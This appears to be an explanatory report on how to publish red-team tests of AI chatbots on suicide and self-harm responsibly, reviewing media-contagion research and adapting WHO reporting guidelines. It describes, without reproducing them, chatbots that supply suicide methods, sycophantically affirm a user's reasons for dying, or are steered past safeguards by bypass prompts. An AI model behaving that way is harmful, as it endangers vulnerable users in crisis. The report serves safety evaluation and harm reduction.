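# How to publish tests of AI models on suicide and self-harm without adding to the risk

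## Why these test results are hard to publish

Many people tell AI chatbots about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of roughly 1.2 million weekly users whose conversations indicate a suicidal plan or intent. Researchers, campaigners and journalists therefore test how the chatbots respond. When a test shows a model giving dangerous advice, the public has good reason to know. But the evidence includes the advice itself, and publishing it in full, as scientists normally would, could bring it to the readers it is most likely to hurt. If the testers withhold everything, nobody else can check the finding and the developer can dismiss it.

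Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call 111 in the United Kingdom, or look up a local service in the international directory Find a Helpline.

### What a test consists of

Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful answers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to American military exercises in which some of a force's own members played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. AI companies run red teams before they release a model. University groups, charities and newspapers run similar tests on products already in use. Some of these are less adversarial, with the tester playing a person in distress and recording the model's replies. In this report, an evaluator is anyone who runs such tests and reports the results, inside or outside an AI company.

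The basic unit of evidence is a test conversation. Bentley and colleagues made 90 of them to validate VERA-MH, an open-source safety test from the mental-health company Spring Health. Clinicians wrote profiles of ten imaginary users who varied in suicide risk, from none to immediate, and in how openly they talked about it. A language model played each user and sent messages, or prompts, to a commercial chatbot, which replied. Each conversation ran for up to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. Another language model, the "judge", rated the same conversations using the same form.

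The form covers whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, stays supportive and keeps to the limits of what an AI should do. On each point, the chatbot's worst behaviour is rated as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, or having high potential for harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed marks for realism, and a developer who wants to contest a result will probably start with that weakness.

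Other designs change the user's side of the conversation. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's messages in advance, so every model gets the same script. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) uses simulated patients over several sessions. All of these designs produce transcripts and ratings, from which the evaluator calculates a failure rate. This is the share of test conversations in which raters judged the model's answer harmful under a stated definition.

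### What developers say their models should do

A test result can only be called a failure against a standard, and the field has not agreed on one. The most useful overview is *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer that Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) prepared for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities and civil-society groups. They wrote it for a March 2026 workshop that OpenAI hosted in its New York offices. Their comparison draws mainly on the companies' public documents as of February 2026, so it mostly shows what the companies have promised to do.

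Most of the companies promise to point users to crisis services, but they differ on whether the model should keep talking. Google says Gemini should redirect high-risk users to crisis resources rather than continue the conversation, though the primer's appendix also shows Gemini answering a query about self-injury with a long list of coping suggestions. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to acknowledge users' feelings, steer them towards professional care and offer calming exercises. Anthropic tries to reduce sycophancy in Claude (the tendency to agree with users even when they express hopelessness) and runs a classifier that triggers a banner with crisis information. xAI forbids using Grok to promote harm to human life, including the user's own, but Grok's crisis referrals are reportedly inconsistent. Meta offers an optional safety filter to developers who build on its Llama models. Saltz and Leibowicz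 found no mention of suicide or self-harm in the terms of use of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

These differences affect what a test result means. An evaluator who marks a model down for ending a conversation abruptly may be penalizing it for doing what its maker intended. Saltz and Leibowicz think that such an ending can itself be harmful because it abandons a user in crisis, and there is a good clinical case for that view. Still, a report should make clear whether it is criticizing the model for failing to follow its maker's stated policy or criticizing the policy itself. The clinical questions are also far from settled. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which followed in June 2026, lists among the open problems how to respond to users who would rather keep talking to the chatbot than accept a referral.

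The policies also change quickly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced short-lived notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. The company reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in its internal tests of long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. Outsiders cannot work out from that figure alone how many conversations still go wrong. Participants in the March workshop broadly agreed that companies' tests of their own systems against their own rubrics are not enough, which is the main argument for outside testing and for publishing the results.

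### Suicide, self-harm and imitation

Suicide is death from an act by which the person meant to die. Suicidal thoughts, or suicidal ideation in clinical language, range from a wish to be dead, with no intention of acting on it, to thoughts of killing oneself that include a plan. Non-suicidal self-harm, which clinicians usually call non-suicidal self-injury, is deliberate damage to one's own body without intent to die. "Self-harm" alone often covers both suicidal and non-suicidal acts. People who injure themselves also have a higher risk of later suicide, and a chatbot that sees only typed words may have trouble distinguishing suicidal from non-suicidal self-harm.

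The Werther effect, also called contagion, is a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide, which researchers attribute to imitation. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP, 2026) links it to reports that sensationalise or glamorise suicide, or that give instructions on methods or locations. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or acts after coverage of people who came through a suicidal crisis. In *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization (WHO) encourages media professionals to focus on such stories.

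Researchers know less about imitation of self-injury than about imitation of suicide, and what they know comes from different material. *Relationship of Social and Behavioral Characteristics to Suicidality in Community Adolescents* describes contagion as relatively underexplored for self-harm. The systematic review *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* found 19 studies of pictures and video. Paris (2025), in *Social contagion, the psychiatric symptom pool and non-suicidal self-injury*, argues that self-injury spreads through peers and the media. *Risk of self-injurious behavior increases in adolescence* cites adolescents who named online images as the main reason they began, but calls peer pressure in this area little studied. Even for suicide, *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* cautions that the association with media coverage may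 not be causal.

If an evaluator withholds a transcript about self-injury because "research shows" that publishing it would spread self-injury, they are extrapolating either from suicide to self-injury or from images to text. Withholding the transcript may well be right, but the evidence for doing so is weaker than "research shows" implies, and the evaluator should say that in the report.

### Three hazards

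Stories about suicide can lead to imitation. A transcript with an imaginary user contains no death, so findings about news coverage of real suicides apply to it only loosely. But a simulated user can be vivid and sympathetic, and the chatbot can appear to endorse their reasons for dying. Papers in this field also refer to real deaths, as Bentley and colleagues do when they cite recent lawsuits. The readers most at risk are adolescents and people already thinking about suicide. They may come across a technical paper's contents without looking for them. For example, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, brought new research to the general readership of *TIME*. Reporting guidelines, such as WHO's published advice on writing about suicide safely, developed around journalism and address imitation most directly.

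Method information is any detail that would help a reader carry out self-harm or suicide, including means, amounts, places and comparisons between them. The VERA-MH rubric rates a chatbot that supplies suicide methods as having high potential for harm, but publishing a transcript as evidence of this failure also publishes the methods. Testing many models makes the problem worse, because an evaluator who sorts the answers by severity ends up with an organised collection of the worst ones. An unredacted appendix would make that collection public, and it would stay online long after the news coverage had faded, available to anyone searching and to students who download the paper for a course. Saltz and Leibowicz cite WHO's ranking of suicide as the third leading cause of death at ages 15 to 29, a range that includes most students.

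A bypass prompt is wording that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. It may contain no method information and nothing upsetting, so an editor looking for distressing passages can easily miss it. It most endangers a user in crisis whom the chatbot has already refused. In principle, the developer can end this danger by repairing the model, though the same wording may still work on a rival product. Repairing a model does not make a published method less usable, so delaying publication helps with bypass prompts but does very little about method information.

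Red-teamers, annotators who rate answers, student research assistants, peer reviewers, editors and the developer's own staff all read the full material before the public sees any of it. Pendse and colleagues collect accounts of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance among red-teamers. It is unclear how common these effects are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research, and Pendse and colleagues argue partly by analogy, from content moderators and from an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a virtual learner they knew was not real. In a study by Anthropic, red-teamers felt positive about their tasks.

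*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) warns that people who review the output of automated attacks face exposure similar to that of people who carry out attacks by hand. Rein and colleagues briefed their contributors beforehand and let them decline tasks without penalty, and Bentley and colleagues' raters had access to their institution's usual mental-health support. A peer reviewer who opens an unlabelled supplementary file has no such protection unless the evaluator arranges it.

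### What accountability requires

To hold a developer to account, a report has to show which product failed, how often and how badly, and provide enough evidence for the developer, a regulator or a rival researcher to test the claim.

*Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out that the same chatbot name can stand for different underlying models over time, so the name alone does not identify what was tested. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist, CHART, which asks researchers to report the model's name and version, its date of release or last update, the route of access, and the day and city of each query. Their review of 137 earlier studies had found that fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of testing or the number of prompts. The route of access matters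 because some safeguards are part of the product rather than the model. An evaluator who reaches the model through a developer interface may never see a crisis banner, for example, and the developer can then fairly object that no ordinary user would have had that conversation.

How often models fail depends heavily on how failure is defined. Across the 25 models that Rein and colleagues tested, the median model met 94.5% of the clinicians' criteria for avoiding harmful content and 46.0% of those for de-escalation. A journalist could use the first figure to report that chatbots are nearly always safe, or the second to report that they fail more often than not, though both describe the same replies. One of the models returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, and a test that treats refusal as safe would count each of those empty replies as a pass.

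The severity of a failure needs to be rated separately, because supplying method information is much worse than leaving out a helpline number. A scale like VERA-MH's can be published safely, but a reader who doubts a rating will want to see the answer behind it.

The CHART checklist, which drew on a survey of 531 clinicians, researchers, editors and others, asks authors to provide their prompts and all of the chatbot's responses. The reasoning is sound, because readers cannot judge a study without seeing its materials, and in a study of advice on vitamin deficiency, complying does almost no harm. But the checklist makes no exception for answers that would be dangerous to print. An evaluator who followed it fully in a study of suicide could publish information about methods together with prompts that bypass the chatbot's safeguards.

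Fewer people need the full test material than will read the report. A developer needs the exact prompts and the model version to reproduce a failure. A regulator will want complete transcripts and a record of how the evaluator obtained them, and a rival researcher needs the prompts and the rating rules. None of them needs this material published in a newspaper or an open appendix. Evaluators can tell the developer about the flaw first and publish after an agreed or announced delay (coordinated disclosure). They can also remove or replace part of a prompt or answer before publication (redaction), or give withheld material only to people who apply, qualify and accept conditions (gated access). *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* comes close to gated access. It withholds its raw transcripts from the public but offers them to researchers and the affected developers on request.

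Under each of these arrangements, the public has to take something on trust, and the developer has a stake in all of them. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a published evaluation captures one point in time and that many of the faults may be gone by the time it appears. A developer who has received the prompts can block those wordings and announce that the problem is solved. If only the developer and the evaluator have the prompts, no one else can tell whether the developer fixed the underlying problem or only blocked the wordings used in the test.

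## What research shows about coverage and suicide

The case for withholding parts of a test conversation rests mostly on research into newspapers and television. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority point to a causal link between media stories and later suicides. Nobody has measured the effect of publishing a chatbot test. Evaluators therefore have to judge which findings about news apply to their own reports, which depends on how large the effects are and what kind of coverage produces them.

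### Deaths after news coverage

The best estimates come from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) included only studies that counted deaths, compared at least one point before the coverage with one after, followed events for no more than two months, and dealt with real rather than fictional suicides. It excluded studies of a single subgroup, such as teenagers, and studies of newly emerging methods that had been rare before the coverage. Of 8,823 references, 31 studies qualified. The researchers rated none of them as having a low risk of bias, and based the main results on the 20 with a moderate risk.

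In 14 pooled studies with a median follow-up of 28 days, suicides in the general population rose by 13% after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. The rate ratio, which divides the rate after the coverage by the rate expected without it, was 1.13, where 1 means no change. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.08 to 1.18. When the coverage reported how the celebrity had died, deaths by the same method rose by 30% across 11 studies (rate ratio 1.30, interval 1.18 to 1.44). General reporting, meaning any coverage that touches on suicide, was followed by no detectable change, with a ratio of 1.002 for each additional article (interval 0.997 to 1.008).

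Results varied considerably across the celebrity studies. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 83.5% for total suicides and 72.1% for suicides by the reported method. So the 13% is an average over quite different situations. Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other public figures, some of whom were regional politicians most people had probably never heard of.

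Percentages like these are easy to misread. Suppose 500 people die by suicide in an ordinary month in a country of 50 million. A ratio of 1.13 means 565 deaths in the month after a celebrity's suicide, an increase of 65, with a confidence interval of 40 to 90. An average resident's risk that month rises from 10 in a million to 11.3 in a million. If 100 of the usual 500 deaths involve the method the celebrity used, a 30% rise adds 30 deaths by that method, with an interval of 18 to 44. The 30 are not additional to the 65, and some of them may be people who would otherwise have died by another method. The baseline here is invented because most of the original studies did not report one, which also prevented Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues from calculating absolute risks.

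The finding of no change is the most relevant of the three, because a report on chatbot tests looks more like general reporting than like news of a celebrity's death, but it is also the weakest. The ratio is for one extra article. If the effect multiplied with each further article, the result would be compatible with anything from a 3% fall to an 8% rise for ten extra articles. The finding rests on only five studies, mostly from one region, with a median follow-up of one day. The studies also counted all kinds of articles together, so the effects of harmful and helpful stories could have cancelled each other out.

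### Features of the article

To find out which parts of an article do harm, researchers have to code articles one by one. The Toronto group that later published *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) did this for 6,367 articles mainly about suicide, from 13 publications between 2011 and 2014. The city had 947 suicides in those years. For each article, the group compared the number of suicides in the seven days starting with publication to the number in a control week, 14 to 8 days before publication.

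The results below are odds ratios. Each is the odds that suicides rose after articles with a given feature, divided by the odds that they rose after articles without it. The ratios are not adjusted for the articles' other features.

| Feature of the article | Articles | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Interval includes no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method in the headline | 225 | 1.36 (1.04–1.77) | No |
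| Method in the text | 3,153 | 1.11 (1.00–1.22) | Borderline |
| Method described in detail | 812 | 1.13 (0.98–1.31) | Yes |
| The word "suicide" in the headline | 1,736 | 0.98 (0.88–1.10) | Yes |
| Photograph of the person who died | 1,220 | 0.96 (0.85–1.09) | Yes |
| Statement that suicide is inevitable | 44 | 1.86 (1.02–3.41) | No |
| Statement approving of suicide | 164 | 1.09 (0.80–1.48) | Yes |
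| Message of hope | 282 | 0.94 (0.74–1.19) | Yes |

Of the features an editor can easily change, naming the suicide method in the headline has the strongest evidence of a link to later suicides. Suicides rose after 51% of articles that did this and about 43% of those that did not. When the researchers adjusted for other features, the ratio rose slightly to 1.41 (1.07 to 1.86). Naming the method in the text had a smaller ratio, and the lower end of its interval was exactly at no effect. The word "suicide" in a headline made no visible difference.

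The table gives only weak support for keeping methods out of headlines, and it settles very little about the finer points of wording. Toronto had four or five suicides in a typical week, so a single death could turn a "fall" into a "rise". The 6,367 articles average more than four a day, and all the articles from one day are matched to the same two weeks of deaths, which probably makes the intervals look more precise than they should. The group also tested dozens of features, and a few of those would cross the threshold by chance. Some of the results look odd. For example, suicides were slightly less likely to rise when the city's press had recently published more articles about suicide.

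### Stories of recovery

Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) gave the name "Papageno effect" to the idea that coverage can also protect people, in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*. The name comes from Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, in which Papageno is about to kill himself when three boys remind him that he has other options. The researchers coded 497 articles from the 11 largest Austrian newspapers in the first half of 2005 and tracked suicide rates in each paper's main market. Twenty-six of the articles were about someone who had thought about suicide but not acted on it. Rates tended to fall after those articles, with a correlation of −0.15, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The researchers also used statistics to group the articles into types, and the type about people who had mastered a crisis had a correlation of −0.11.

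Those correlations are small, and the Toronto table shows no benefit from a message of hope. A later study by the same group, *Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022), may explain why. It looked at the story an article tells as a whole, and found that suicides in Toronto fell after stories of survival and rose after harmful ones. A hopeful sentence at the end of an article about a death may help less than an article about someone who lived.

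Randomised trials give better evidence here, because chance decides who reads what. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained the original data from all eight eligible trials, with 2,350 participants in Austria and Australia. Some participants got a recovery story, such as a two-page newspaper article or a short video. Others got something similar in form on an unrelated subject, such as flu vaccination. The main analysis used six of the trials and included only participants who were already vulnerable, usually defined as scoring above the median for suicidal thoughts at the start. Among them, the stories lowered suicidal ideation by 0.22 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant given a recovery story then had less suicidal ideation than about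 59% of the comparison group.

Across all participants in the same six trials, the reduction was 0.06, with an interval that includes zero. When trials in which a peer or a professional told the story were added, the reduction for vulnerable people was 0.13, with an interval that just includes zero. The stories had no clear influence on willingness to seek help. The team decided to focus on vulnerable participants after registering the study, which calls for some caution, although they disclosed the change and had a sensible reason for it. Half of the trials measured the outcome immediately after exposure, and none went beyond four weeks. Several inferred suicidal ideation from a questionnaire about reasons for living. No trial was nearly large enough to measure an effect on deaths.

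Later work covers more formats and audiences. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* studied patients because, according to its introduction, earlier trials had all used the general population or online samples. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports experimental evidence that influencers' posts can have a preventive effect. For *A "Papageno" Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* (2025), Harness, Gardner and colleagues filmed young adults talking about how they came through a crisis. Their pilot had no control group and measured only whether viewers found the films acceptable and appropriate.

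This research does not show that printing a helpline number protects anyone. In the 2010 Austrian study, suicide rates tended to rise after articles with contact details for a support service (a correlation of 0.10), perhaps because editors attach such details to the most alarming stories. The association weakened when the researchers accounted for other features. A helpline number is worth printing for readers who need it, but it does not offset a harmful passage elsewhere in the same document.

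### Self-injury and images

There are no figures for non-suicidal self-injury comparable to the 13% and the 30%. The 2020 meta-analysis and the Toronto and Austrian studies counted only deaths. The small body of self-harm research mentioned earlier covers pictures and videos, not typed conversations.

Photographs in suicide coverage were not associated with deaths in either Toronto or Austria. But these newspaper pictures are mostly portraits, so the result doesn't show that pictures of injuries are safe. An evaluator whose test produces images or detailed descriptions of self-injury has to rely on general caution and on the accounts of young people who say such pictures influenced them.

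### Doubts about the evidence

Almost all the research on harmful effects is ecological, meaning that it compares coverage with death counts for a whole city or country. Nobody knows whether the people who died had seen the coverage. A famous person's death also reaches the public through friends, social media and shared grief, whatever journalists write. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* reports that after an internationally known actor died in 2014, suicides rose by about 10% in each of the United States, Canada and Australia. Prevention groups in Canada and Australia had worked successfully with journalists to improve coverage, while American outlets had followed the guidelines only moderately well. The rise may therefore have been due mostly to the actor's fame and only slightly to how the stories were worded.

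The pattern by method is the best evidence against confounding. A recession or a hard winter that coincided with a celebrity's death might increase suicides, but there is no reason to expect it to increase suicides by one method in particular. Most of the pooled studies also allowed for seasons and long-term trends. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also cite studies of individuals, including laboratory experiments with films, in which suicide-related material worsened people's mood or increased their suicidal thoughts, especially if they had contemplated suicide before.

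The literature as a whole is less uniform than Domaradzki's summary suggests. In a 2005 review of 55 studies, which the 2020 meta-analysis discusses, only 36% of the findings showed a Werther effect. That review is a poor guide because it recorded only whether suicides had gone up, not by how much, and did not account for the quality of the studies. We would also expect a low percentage if celebrity coverage does harm and most other coverage does not.

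Publication bias is harder to dismiss, because if journals prefer striking results, a meta-analysis will miss studies that found nothing. Sisask and Värnik raised a similar concern in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (2012), their review of 56 articles. The celebrity studies that the 2020 team pooled had suspiciously few results close to no effect, and a formal test confirmed the imbalance, so the 13% figure is probably somewhat too high. It drops to 10% when the team adds the weaker studies, and also when they count one much-studied celebrity only once. The studies behind the 30% figure for deaths by the reported method show no such imbalance, although a test on 11 studies can easily miss one.

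The field is also small. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, Jane Pirkis and Mark Sinyor have worked on many of these studies, including the meta-analyses, and some of the same researchers promote reporting guidelines to journalists. They publish their null results, which counts in their favour, but it would be good if other groups repeated the main analyses.

There is good evidence that suicides rise after coverage of a celebrity's suicide, probably by closer to 10% than 13%, and that publicity for a method leads to more deaths by that method. The evidence that ordinary articles about suicide cause deaths is weak.

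### Whether guidelines change anything

If coverage can cause deaths, better coverage should prevent some. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, articles were 33% more likely to leave out a description of the method (interval 15% to 53%). They were also more likely to give accurate facts about suicide and less likely to reduce a death to a single cause. The team found no clear improvement on the other ten recommendations it could assess, including those on photographs and on naming the location.

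Only three of the studies measured deaths. Their combined results showed a suicide rate 3% lower after the guidelines were introduced, with an uncertainty interval from 16% lower to 11% higher. The rate fell most in Austria, and the fall was clearest in regions where the people who wrote the guidelines worked closely with journalists.

The other two studies were Canadian. *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* examined what changed after national guidelines were published in 2009. Ten potentially harmful features became less common, including front-page placement and depictions of methods, but the number of suicides did not change. The second study, by Sinyor and colleagues, assessed a campaign of forums, symposia and new guidelines that began in 2015 by comparing random samples of Toronto articles from before and after. The share that mentioned a method in the text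 fell from 53% to 18%, and the share that listed community resources rose from 1% to 28%, but the share that gave a simplistic explanation for a suicide also rose, from 9% to 21%. Of the 3,065 articles from 2020 and 2021, 55% told the story of a death or an attempt and fewer than 4% told a story of survival.

Monthly suicides in the Toronto area averaged 70 before the campaign ended and 62 afterwards. In the time-series analysis, which adjusted for economic conditions and population size, the estimated fall was 5.4 deaths a month and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes comparison with earlier years difficult.

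The Canadian results leave open whether guidelines reduce suicides. Given the uncertainty in the Toronto analysis, deaths would have had to fall by nearly seven a month, about a tenth of the total, for the change to count as statistically significant. Few people would expect that much from a change in the wording of news stories, when even a celebrity's death changes the total by about the same proportion, and only for a month or two. Evaluators who follow guidelines can reasonably say that they are removing the kind of detail most strongly linked to harm while giving up little themselves, but not that guidelines have been shown to reduce suicides in general.

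### From news stories to test reports

All of the research so far concerns stories in which a real person died or came close to it, whereas a typical test report has an imaginary user and no death. Understanding how coverage leads to deaths can help show which findings apply to test reports. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest three mechanisms: readers identify with the person who died, repeated coverage makes suicide seem a normal response to trouble, and readers learn about or are reminded of a method. The conclusions below about test reports are inferences, and some are much better supported than others.

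Identification with the person who died carries over least from news coverage to published tests. The celebrity findings appear to depend on fame, since the rise after an entertainer's death was about twice as large as after the deaths of other public figures, and a simulated user has no fame. Identification may also come from similarity. In *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide*, Austrian researchers tested whether the risk depends on how closely the people who later died resembled the person in the news. A simulated user could well resemble a reader, since a profile of a lonely student who has just failed an exam will fit thousands of people. The first person and confiding tone of a chat also make it more intimate than a news report.

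It is unclear whether fiction weakens the effect. The 2010 Austrian study found no association between articles with fictional content and suicide rates, but it included only 22 such articles. Laboratory research with films suggests that invented characters can affect vulnerable viewers. The recovery trials show that a text of about 500 words on one person's crisis can shift vulnerable readers' thinking for the better. A transcript of similar length in which the user's crisis worsens and the chatbot goes along with it might plausibly have the opposite effect, but nobody has tested this. The inference applies to long, continuous transcripts, and hardly at all to a table of scores or a one-line summary of a user's profile.

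Publishing a chatbot's replies could normalise suicide. When a model tells a user that their reasons for dying make sense, or that nothing will get better, anyone who prints the reply is publishing a statement in favour of suicide from a product that many readers trust. In the Toronto data, statements that suicide is inevitable had the highest ratio in the table, but only 44 articles contained one. Statements of approval, which are closer to what a sycophantic chatbot produces, had no clear association with deaths. Coders also struggled to recognise them consistently, so Sinyor and colleagues dropped the category from their later study. Evaluators have some reason to paraphrase such replies, or to follow them immediately with a clear correction, but the evidence is weak and they should say so.

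Even a sober research report might do harm by adding to the volume of talk about suicide. In the Austrian study, suicide rates tended to rise after articles that focused on suicide research (a correlation of 0.12) and after articles that quoted experts (0.13), the kinds of newspaper article that most resemble coverage of a chatbot study. Neither correlation remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other features of the articles. They suspected the framing, since articles full of research and statistics often also referred to a suicide epidemic or repeated myths. In Toronto, suicides were more likely to fall after articles about public policy, the nearest equivalent in that study. Together with the null result for general reporting, these findings give evaluators no good reason to suppress failure rates, but they do give a mild reason to avoid presenting them as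 a wave of chatbot deaths.

Of the findings on news coverage, those about method information apply best to published chatbot tests, because a reader can learn a method from a text that doesn't report a death. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues call the mechanism availability, meaning that coverage brings a method to mind and makes someone who is already considering suicide more likely to choose it. A chatbot's answer could do this as well as a news story, and possibly better, because news stories usually mention a method in passing, while a chatbot that fails badly may explain it, compare it with others and answer follow-up questions.

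The 30% figure can't be applied directly to published AI tests. It comes from stories that combined a method with a celebrity's death, and no one can say how much of the rise would remain without the celebrity. The figure may be too low for unfamiliar methods, because the 2020 meta-analysis excluded 19 reports on emerging methods, where readers would have learned something new. Scotti Requena and colleagues cite several of these episodes as evidence that explicit detail can substantially increase deaths. A model trained on much of the internet can mention a method that most readers have never heard of.

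The studies that coded articles for detail about suicide methods do not show that more detailed articles do more harm, which counts against the idea that such detail causes deaths. The Toronto ratio for detailed descriptions was 1.13, with an interval that includes no effect. In Austria, articles with step-by-step information had a correlation of only 0.05, well within the range of chance. However, newspapers rarely print the sort of detail that a chatbot can supply, so these studies compared vague articles with slightly less vague ones and are weak evidence about the effect of full instructions. The case for removing method information from a test report therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, a measured effect in a related setting, and the fact that readers can understand that a model gave dangerous advice without reading the advice. These reasons seem sufficient, though they fall short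 of proof.

Audience size matters to all of these inferences. A technical paper may have a few hundred readers, most of them professionals, while celebrity news reaches nearly everyone. The 2010 study found larger changes in suicide rates where more people read the newspaper in question, which would fit an effect that grows with exposure. But it compared the size of the changes without separating increases from decreases, and rates in small regions vary more by chance. It is still reasonable to assume that a passage does more harm in a national newspaper than in an appendix, and an evaluator cannot control which passages a newspaper will pick up.

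Death counts are unlikely ever to settle these questions. If 100,000 people read a news story about a chatbot test, about one of them would die by suicide in an ordinary month, at the rate of the invented country above. A 13% increase on that would be impossible to detect, although across many such stories it would still lead to more deaths. Researchers could learn more from a randomised trial modelled on the recovery-story studies. They could give volunteers a summary of a failed conversation, a carefully edited transcript or an unrelated article, and measure suicidal thoughts before and after, with clinical support at hand. They could not ethically include a version with the method information left in, so they will probably have to infer the effect of printing it.

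## Applying suicide-reporting guidelines to a technical paper

No one has yet run a trial with test transcripts, so evaluators have to use guidelines that suicide-prevention groups wrote for journalists. The fourth edition of the international guidelines, published by WHO and IASP in 2023, lists six things to do and eight to avoid. It is written mainly for reporters and editors, but also for anyone else who speaks publicly about suicide, which includes people who publish chatbot tests.

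Three other guidelines are also useful. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *Ethical Reporting Guidelines for Media* is stricter about headlines and opening paragraphs. *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), from Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, is the newest. *#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023) is for people aged 12 to 25 who post online, and covers self-harm and fiction as well as suicide.

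Neither WHO nor Samaritans mentions AI in its guidelines. IASP's latest media brief, *Suicide and The Role of The Media* by Niederkrotenthaler and Reidenberg, still refers journalists to WHO, #chatsafe and Samaritans. The nearest thing to advice on covering AI is *AI chatbots and mental health* (2025), a training session at which the Association of Health Care Journalists brought together two psychiatrists and a reporter, but it produced no set of rules. The session's announcement used the phrase "commit suicide", which WHO asks writers to avoid because it suggests a crime.

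### WHO's advice, item by item

No guideline for publishing tests of AI models on suicide seems to exist yet. The first column of the table summarizes WHO's advice, and the other two interpret what it means for a paper.

| WHO's advice | Title, abstract, figures and results tables | Appendix and code repository |
|---|---|---|
| Don't describe the method | State what type of information the model gave, such as instructions or amounts, and leave out the content | Keep methods out of prompts, sample answers, file names and category labels |
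| Don't name the place | Leave out places that the model or the simulated user mentions | Search the data for place names and map links |
| Don't report the details of a suicide note | Say that the model drafted a note, and don't quote it | Leave drafted notes out of the sample answers |
| Don't use sensational headlines | Choose a plain title with no method and no line from a chatbot | Do the same for the names of the dataset and repository |
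| Don't use photographs, footage, recordings or links | Use charts instead of screenshots, and no pictures of people in distress | Remove links that the model supplied |
| Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide | Give failure rates with the number of conversations, and avoid words like "epidemic" | Paraphrase replies that approve of suicide |
| Don't reduce a suicide to one cause | Don't write that a chatbot caused a death | Give simulated users several difficulties, not a single trigger |
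| Don't make it the top story or repeat it unduly | Describe the worst failure once, in the body of the paper | Keep examples off the repository's front page, and moderate comments |
| Do say where to find help | Put it directly after the abstract | Repeat it at the top of the front page and of any sensitive appendix |
| Do give accurate facts about suicide | Correct a model's false claim where it appears | Explain the correct answer in the rating guide |
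| Do report how people cope and seek help | Describe the safe answers as well as the failures | Publish safe answers in full where possible |
| Do take particular care with celebrity suicides | Avoid using a famous death as an example | Replace celebrities' names in prompts |
| Do take care when interviewing bereaved people and those with lived experience | Show them what the paper says about them before it comes out | Remove details that could identify them |
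| Do recognise that the work may affect media professionals | Tell reviewers and editors what the paper contains before they open it | Label sensitive files clearly |

A results table can break the rule on methods even if it contains no instructions. If the rows are methods and the columns are chatbots, a reader can look up which product will discuss which method. Rows for types of failure, such as giving instructions or comparing options, are enough for most readers. Researchers can still report the city where they ran each query, which the CHART checklist asks for, without breaking the rule on places, because that city does not indicate where anyone might die.

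Screenshots can serve as evidence, but they're also the part of a paper that people are most likely to copy, and WHO warns that vulnerable readers can recall pictures linked to suicide later, during a crisis of their own. Blurring the sensitive words is easy to get wrong. Thorn and colleagues list as unsafe any image that blurs a method while the accompanying text reveals it, and in a paper that text could be the caption or the description written for blind readers. AFSP advises against pictures of people in sadness or pain, so papers should also leave out stock photographs of hunched figures.

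Code repositories need a separate check because the names of suicide methods can appear in places that are easy to overlook, such as the keyword lists that automated filters use. Deleted files usually stay in a repository's history, so it is safer to build a new public repository from cleaned files than to clean the one the team worked in. WHO advises news sites to switch off, or at least monitor, comments on stories about a particular suicide. A repository's discussion page poses a similar risk, because a stranger could post a bypass prompt there that the evaluator had withheld.

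WHO asks writers not to call a suicide "successful" or "unsuccessful", because the words imply that death is a desirable outcome. In red-teaming, security researchers write "successful attempt" when a prompt gets past a safeguard. In a paper on suicide, readers could take that phrase to mean a death. Wording such as "the model failed in 12 of 60 conversations" avoids the problem.

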